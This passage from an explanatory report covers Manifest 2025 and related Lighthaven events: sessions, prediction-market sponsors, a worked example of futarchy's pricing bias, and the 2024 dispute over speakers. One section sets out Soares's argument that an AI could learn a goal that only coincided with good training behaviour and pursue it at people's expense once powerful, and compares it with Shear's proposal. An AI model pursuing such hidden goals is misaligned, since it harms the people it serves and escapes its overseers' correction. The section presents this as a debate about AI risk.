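No attendance figures, ratings or student reviews of the 2025 camp seem to be public. The website's estimate of about 300 people is for those in town for the season, not those who took a branch. Only Heicklen and Kingsley seem to have described how their courses went. Both enjoyed themselves, but as the teachers they are not the best judges of their own courses.

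The 2024 camp was much looser, with coworking, shared meals and whatever attendees organised. More than 100 people had bought tickets before it began, and the organisers expected 20 to 30 to live on site. They suggested activities such as hackathons, jam sessions and toasting marshmallows. When someone with a remote job asked whether to take the whole week off, an organiser replied that they could work for two or three days if they wanted.

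The trading bootcamp, one of the main attractions of 2025, also came out of that week. The person organising the 2024 camp asked Heicklen to run one, which she had taught casually to high school students for free. She agreed without much thought, and also accepted an invitation to discuss it on McKenzie's podcast. Listeners then asked when they could pay to attend the next one. She ran her first paid bootcamp that August, and it grew into the company Arbor.

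For 2026, Manifest's organisers went back to describing the camp much as they had in 2024, as a peaceful week of coworking and late-night conversation around the campfire. They said only that there might be multi-day workshops.

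## Manifest, 6 to 8 June

Manifest closed the season with a weekend on forecasting, prediction markets and anything else that interested attendees. The organisers scheduled talks on a main stage in advance, and attendees could run their own sessions in other rooms. There was always a prepared talk to go to, so someone could host a session for six enthusiasts without leaving everyone else with nothing to do.

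On Friday evening, the organisers let the public onto the campus for free for a night market and career fair. Vendors at earlier night markets had sold crafts, books and the right to choose a baby's middle name. The weekend also included a prediction-market game show, live polls on contentious questions and a poker tournament with former professionals.

Polymarket was the headline sponsor, with Substack and Kalshi on the next tier. Unlike Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi run prediction markets for real money, which tend to be more accurate. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025), published the week of the festival, cites a comparison in which Manifold did worse than other platforms on shared questions. It still defends Manifold because it covers many more questions and its prices are well calibrated, meaning events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

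### A market on every guest

People could also bet on who would turn up. Manifest (2025), the festival's website, showed a market beside each of 16 headline guests, all of whom had told the organisers they were coming. Fourteen markets settled at 100%, including those on the statistician Nate Silver, Scott Alexander, the economist Robin Hanson and Substack's chief executive, Chris Best. The markets on Michael Lewis, the author of *The Big Short*, and Luana Lopes Lara, a co-founder of Kalshi, settled at 0%. These final prices show who came, but not whether traders had expected the two absences.

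The site listed another 35 people under the heading "Plus good odds on", without a market for each. Several speakers on the AI programme, including Nate Soares, Noam Brown and Sholto Douglas, were only on this second list. The organisers thought the people on it would probably come, but the list does not confirm who attended.

### Soares and Shear

Manifest's *Schedule* listed a Sunday session called "Nate Soares and Emmett Shear Fight About AI". Shear co-founded the streaming site Twitch, was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023 and now runs the AI company Softmax. No recording or account of the debate seems to be public, so the positions below are ones the two men have argued elsewhere.

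Soares, who had discussed AI with Aaronson at LessOnline a week earlier, stresses that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece. Training rewards good behaviour but doesn't determine which goal produces it. He and Yudkowsky compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who sought sweet food because it supplied energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Similarly, an AI could acquire a goal that merely coincided with good behaviour in training, then pursue it at our expense once it was powerful enough. Soares wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence.

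Shear also takes the danger seriously, but he doesn't think control is the solution, because an AI that follows every order is only as safe as the person giving the orders. He instead proposes "organic alignment", in which AIs learn to care about the people and other AIs around them, as members of a healthy group do. One of his models is how cells cooperate in a body. Organic alignment also came up in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI News Crossover*, a podcast with Liron Shapira of Doom Debates.

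Both men argue from biology, so it matters whose example is more like AI. Cells in a body cooperate largely because they share nearly all their genes and can usually pass them on only through the body's eggs or sperm, and even so, some become cancerous. People and AIs are not bound together in this way. Human friendship is a better example for Shear, because people become attached to strangers and even to animals. But human sympathy developed over a long history of people depending on each other, and an AI might cooperate only as long as it needs partners.

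Soares and Shear disagree most about whether care that an AI learned among equals would last once it no longer needed anyone. Experiments with weak AIs can show whether they cooperate, but not how an AI would treat people after becoming far more powerful than them. That is a good reason for Soares's caution, though it doesn't prove that Shear's method would fail. Shear's worry about obedience is also reasonable, and it applies to the gentler ending of AI 2027, in which a committee is all-powerful.

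### Prophecy, reasoning and slop

Scott Alexander gave a talk titled "Forecasting Transformative AI Using The Book Of Revelation". The title sounds like a parody of serious reports such as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimated when transformative AI would arrive partly by comparing the computing power needed to train it with that of the human brain. Critics often compare AI forecasts to religious prophecy, and Alexander had just helped write the year's most famous AI forecast.

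Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, was due to speak on "Learning to Reason with LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots). OpenAI had used the same title in September 2024 when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. During training, it attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the process reinforces working that leads to correct answers. The model learns habits such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach. OpenAI found that o1 was more accurate when it had longer to think, which gave developers a way to improve results besides training bigger models.

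Douglas, who works at Anthropic, and Ben Cohen of Substack spoke about how AI is changing hiring in the tech industry. Another panel discussed writing and "slop", a term for low-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI. The panelists were Alexander, the essayist Gwern Branwen, the novelist Alexander Wales and Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. Detailed accounts of both sessions are hard to find.

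The programme also listed a solo talk by Shear on the history of predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors.

### Futarchy

Robin Hanson held a session on the question "Can Futarchy fix culture?" Under futarchy, a system of government he proposed, voters or their representatives would agree on a measure of national welfare, which might combine income, health and leisure. Traders in prediction markets would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and the government would adopt the policies they rated most likely to improve it.

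Suppose welfare is measured from 0 to 100 and a contract pays $1 for each point it reaches in five years. Two markets open for this contract. Trades in the first, where the price is $62, count only if the policy passes, and trades in the second, where the price is $58, count only if it fails. After the decision, the market whose condition wasn't met cancels its trades and returns everyone's money.

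A trader in the first market therefore only has to think about what happens if the policy passes, because she gets her $62 back if it fails. Since traders expect welfare to be four points higher with the policy than without it, a government using futarchy would adopt it.

A standard objection is that the two prices may differ for reasons unrelated to the policy's effects. Suppose a stimulus programme always adds 4 points to welfare. Booms and recessions are equally likely, and without the programme welfare would be 70 in a boom and 50 in a recession. The government decides for itself, and passes the programme in 90% of recessions and 10% of booms.

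Passing the programme is then a sign of recession. The price should be 0.9 × 54 + 0.1 × 74 = 56 in the first market and 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68 in the second, so the programme appears to do 12 points of harm even though it helps by 4 points.

Hanson replies that this bias arises when the people deciding know something that traders don't. He argues that it should mostly disappear if the prices determine the decision, at a time everyone knows in advance, and officials can trade on what they know.

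As a further safeguard, the government could decide a small share of cases by lottery and let trades count only in those cases. A lottery is as likely to pass the programme in a boom as in a recession, so the prices would be 64 and 60, and the gap would be the true 4 points. However, the lottery would sometimes pick the policy that traders think is worse. Most trades would also be refunded, which gives traders less reason to research carefully.

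The link with culture goes back to Hanson's talk at the 2024 festival, where he argued that variety among cultures and natural selection used to keep them on track, and that both forces are now far weaker. It is less clear how futarchy would help, because people have to agree on a goal before markets can serve it. If a culture's values have gone wrong, it may choose the wrong goal and pursue it efficiently.

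### Elections, trading firms and sport

Noah Sternig of Kalshi described the company's internal arguments and decisions during the 2024 US election. At the time of the previous Manifest, in June 2024, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates prediction markets in the US, was proposing to ban real-money betting on elections, and the festival held a panel on the politics of the proposal. Kalshi beat the regulator in court that autumn and opened markets on the presidential race. By Manifest 2025, the regulator had dropped its appeal, although *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* also reports that Arizona had sent Kalshi a cease-and-desist order.

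David Shor, head of data science at Blue Rose Research, and Jesse Richardson were on the programme for a "deep dive" into political forecasting. Ric Best of the trading firm Susquehanna had a session called "Market Making at Scale". Market makers offer to buy and sell at any time, so other people can trade without waiting for a partner. The main risk they face is adverse selection, which Trading Bootcamp had covered on the same campus that week.

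Even a busy market can only reflect what its traders know. In May 2025, minutes before Robert Prevost became pope, traders on Polymarket put his chances at 0.3%. One such surprise doesn't prove that the market was badly calibrated, since events with a 0.3% chance should happen three times in a thousand. But cardinals vote in secret, so traders had very little information.

Another 2025 session discussed whether trading and gambling had gone too far in the US. By 2026, the year of the next Manifest, the question had become more pressing for the festival's sponsors. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) reports that sport made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80% of Polymarket's.

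These figures are a long way from the hope that prediction markets would help society make better decisions, though a small market on an epidemic may be more useful to the public than a huge one on a football match. Scott Alexander, who had promoted prediction markets for years, wrote in *Mantic Monday*, "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad." In his defence, he said that in 2021 it hadn't seemed plausible that a government would keep the normal restrictions on sports gambling while letting prediction markets offer as much of it as they liked.

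### Compared with 2024

No attendance figure or average rating for Manifest 2025 seems to be public. The organisers aimed for 500 to 700 people in 2024 and 500 to 650 in 2026, so the 2025 festival was probably a similar size. Some attendees liked it enough to organise a one-day version in Washington that November, which sold out in six days and had 62 participants.

The crowd was also varied in 2024. A writer for Kalshi (2024), which sponsored the festival that year, met "effective altruists and degenerate gamblers, tech founders and A.I. doomers". Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many worry about AI.

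Both years had prominent sessions on AI, but the 2024 programme dealt more directly with what companies and governments should do about it. The 2024 Manifest schedule lists a session by Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defines AI Safety Levels based on what a model can do. If tests show that a model has reached a more dangerous level of ability, Anthropic is supposed to strengthen its protections. Mann planned to explain how those tests could also help people predict when transformative AI will arrive.

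Holly Elmore of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of more powerful systems, was to debate Brian Chau of Alliance for the Future on whether to slow AI down or speed it up. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had a session called "What will March 2020 for AI look like?", a reference to the month when many governments suddenly began to treat Covid as an emergency.

*Situational Awareness* was the essay people most wanted to discuss in 2024. In it, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted rapid AI progress and a race with China. It had a reading group and a session on turning its claims into questions that people could bet on. AI 2027 was similarly prominent in 2025, though mostly at LessOnline and Summer Camp.

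Another 2024 panel discussed why people disagree so much about AI risk. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, joined Scott Alexander and the facilitator Misha Glouberman. The institute had brought together people with very different estimates of the danger and had them argue at length, but hardly anyone changed their mind. This is awkward for a community that believes people can settle disagreements by sharing evidence. One explanation is that the two sides disagree about events decades away, so little that happens in the next few years would prove either side wrong.

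Forecasting bots were another subject in 2024. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, announced a tournament with $120,000 in prizes for the best bots, which it wanted to help track the gap in skill between people and AI. It also ran a workshop where people could build their own bots. The researcher Danny Halawi told prospective attendees that language models were becoming competitive with human forecasters but were not yet superhuman.

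### The dispute over speakers

The 2024 festival also drew criticism for some of its guests' views on race and genetics. The criticism began before the festival opened, when members of an effective altruist forum objected to the invitation of Malcolm and Simone Collins, who campaign for higher birth rates. One commenter worried about giving a platform to people with a reputation for supporting eugenics, the idea of improving the human population by influencing who has children or which children they have.

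The organisers replied that they often invited interesting people from outside forecasting, and that the Collinses had written about forms of government and used prediction markets in their education charity. Their panel at the previous Manifest had been among the highest rated. One organiser disliked their videos' inflammatory titles but had found the Collinses friendly and reasonable in person. He said he had spent only a minute or two on their work and was relying on his colleagues' judgement.

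A critic answered that inviting a speaker suggests respect for how they think and argue, even if it doesn't mean endorsing all their ideas. The critic had the better argument, because being pleasant in person is little evidence that someone's public work is honest or careful, and the organiser who defended the invitation had barely looked at the speaker's work.

A week after the festival, on 16 June 2024, the Guardian published a report by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston with a headline about Sam Bankman-Fried funding "a group with racist ties". Bankman-Fried had founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and was in prison for fraud. According to Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024), the report alleged that Lightcone had used his money to buy Lighthaven and that conferences there had given a platform to racists, misogynists and eugenicists. Oliver Habryka, who runs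 Lightcone, denied that FTX money had gone towards buying the venue.

Quillette called the Guardian's reporting shabby. Bentham's Bulldog (2024), in *Against the Guardian's hit piece on Manifest*, complained of "bizarre factual errors", one of which the newspaper had to correct. He also argued that finding a few members who have said bad things doesn't discredit a group. He is not a neutral observer, since Manifest later used his praise to advertise the 2025 festival.

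The errors made the report less reliable but didn't settle whether Manifest had invited people with racist views. One forum commenter was frustrated that the debate on Twitter was nearly all about the mistakes and hardly touched the unchallenged allegations. The commenter wanted the political writer Richard Hanania kept well away from effective altruism. An attendee who also thought the article was flawed complained that some people at the events claimed an interest in "demographics" as a polite cover for racism.

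Genetics was on the programme. In his 2024 session, Jonathan Anomaly predicted that parents would soon be able to select embryos for intelligence and personality, and that this would lead elites to accept that genes strongly influence these traits. Discussing that prediction isn't racist in itself, but a defence of discussing it doesn't automatically extend to claims about genetic differences between races, which are a separate subject.

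The 2025 guest list suggests that the organisers changed their approach only a little. It left out the Collinses and Anomaly but included Hanania, the physicist Steve Hsu and a blogger called Cremieux. Hsu and Cremieux have both written about genetics and intelligence. All three guests were listed as having "good odds" rather than as headline guests, and none appeared in the published preview of the programme.
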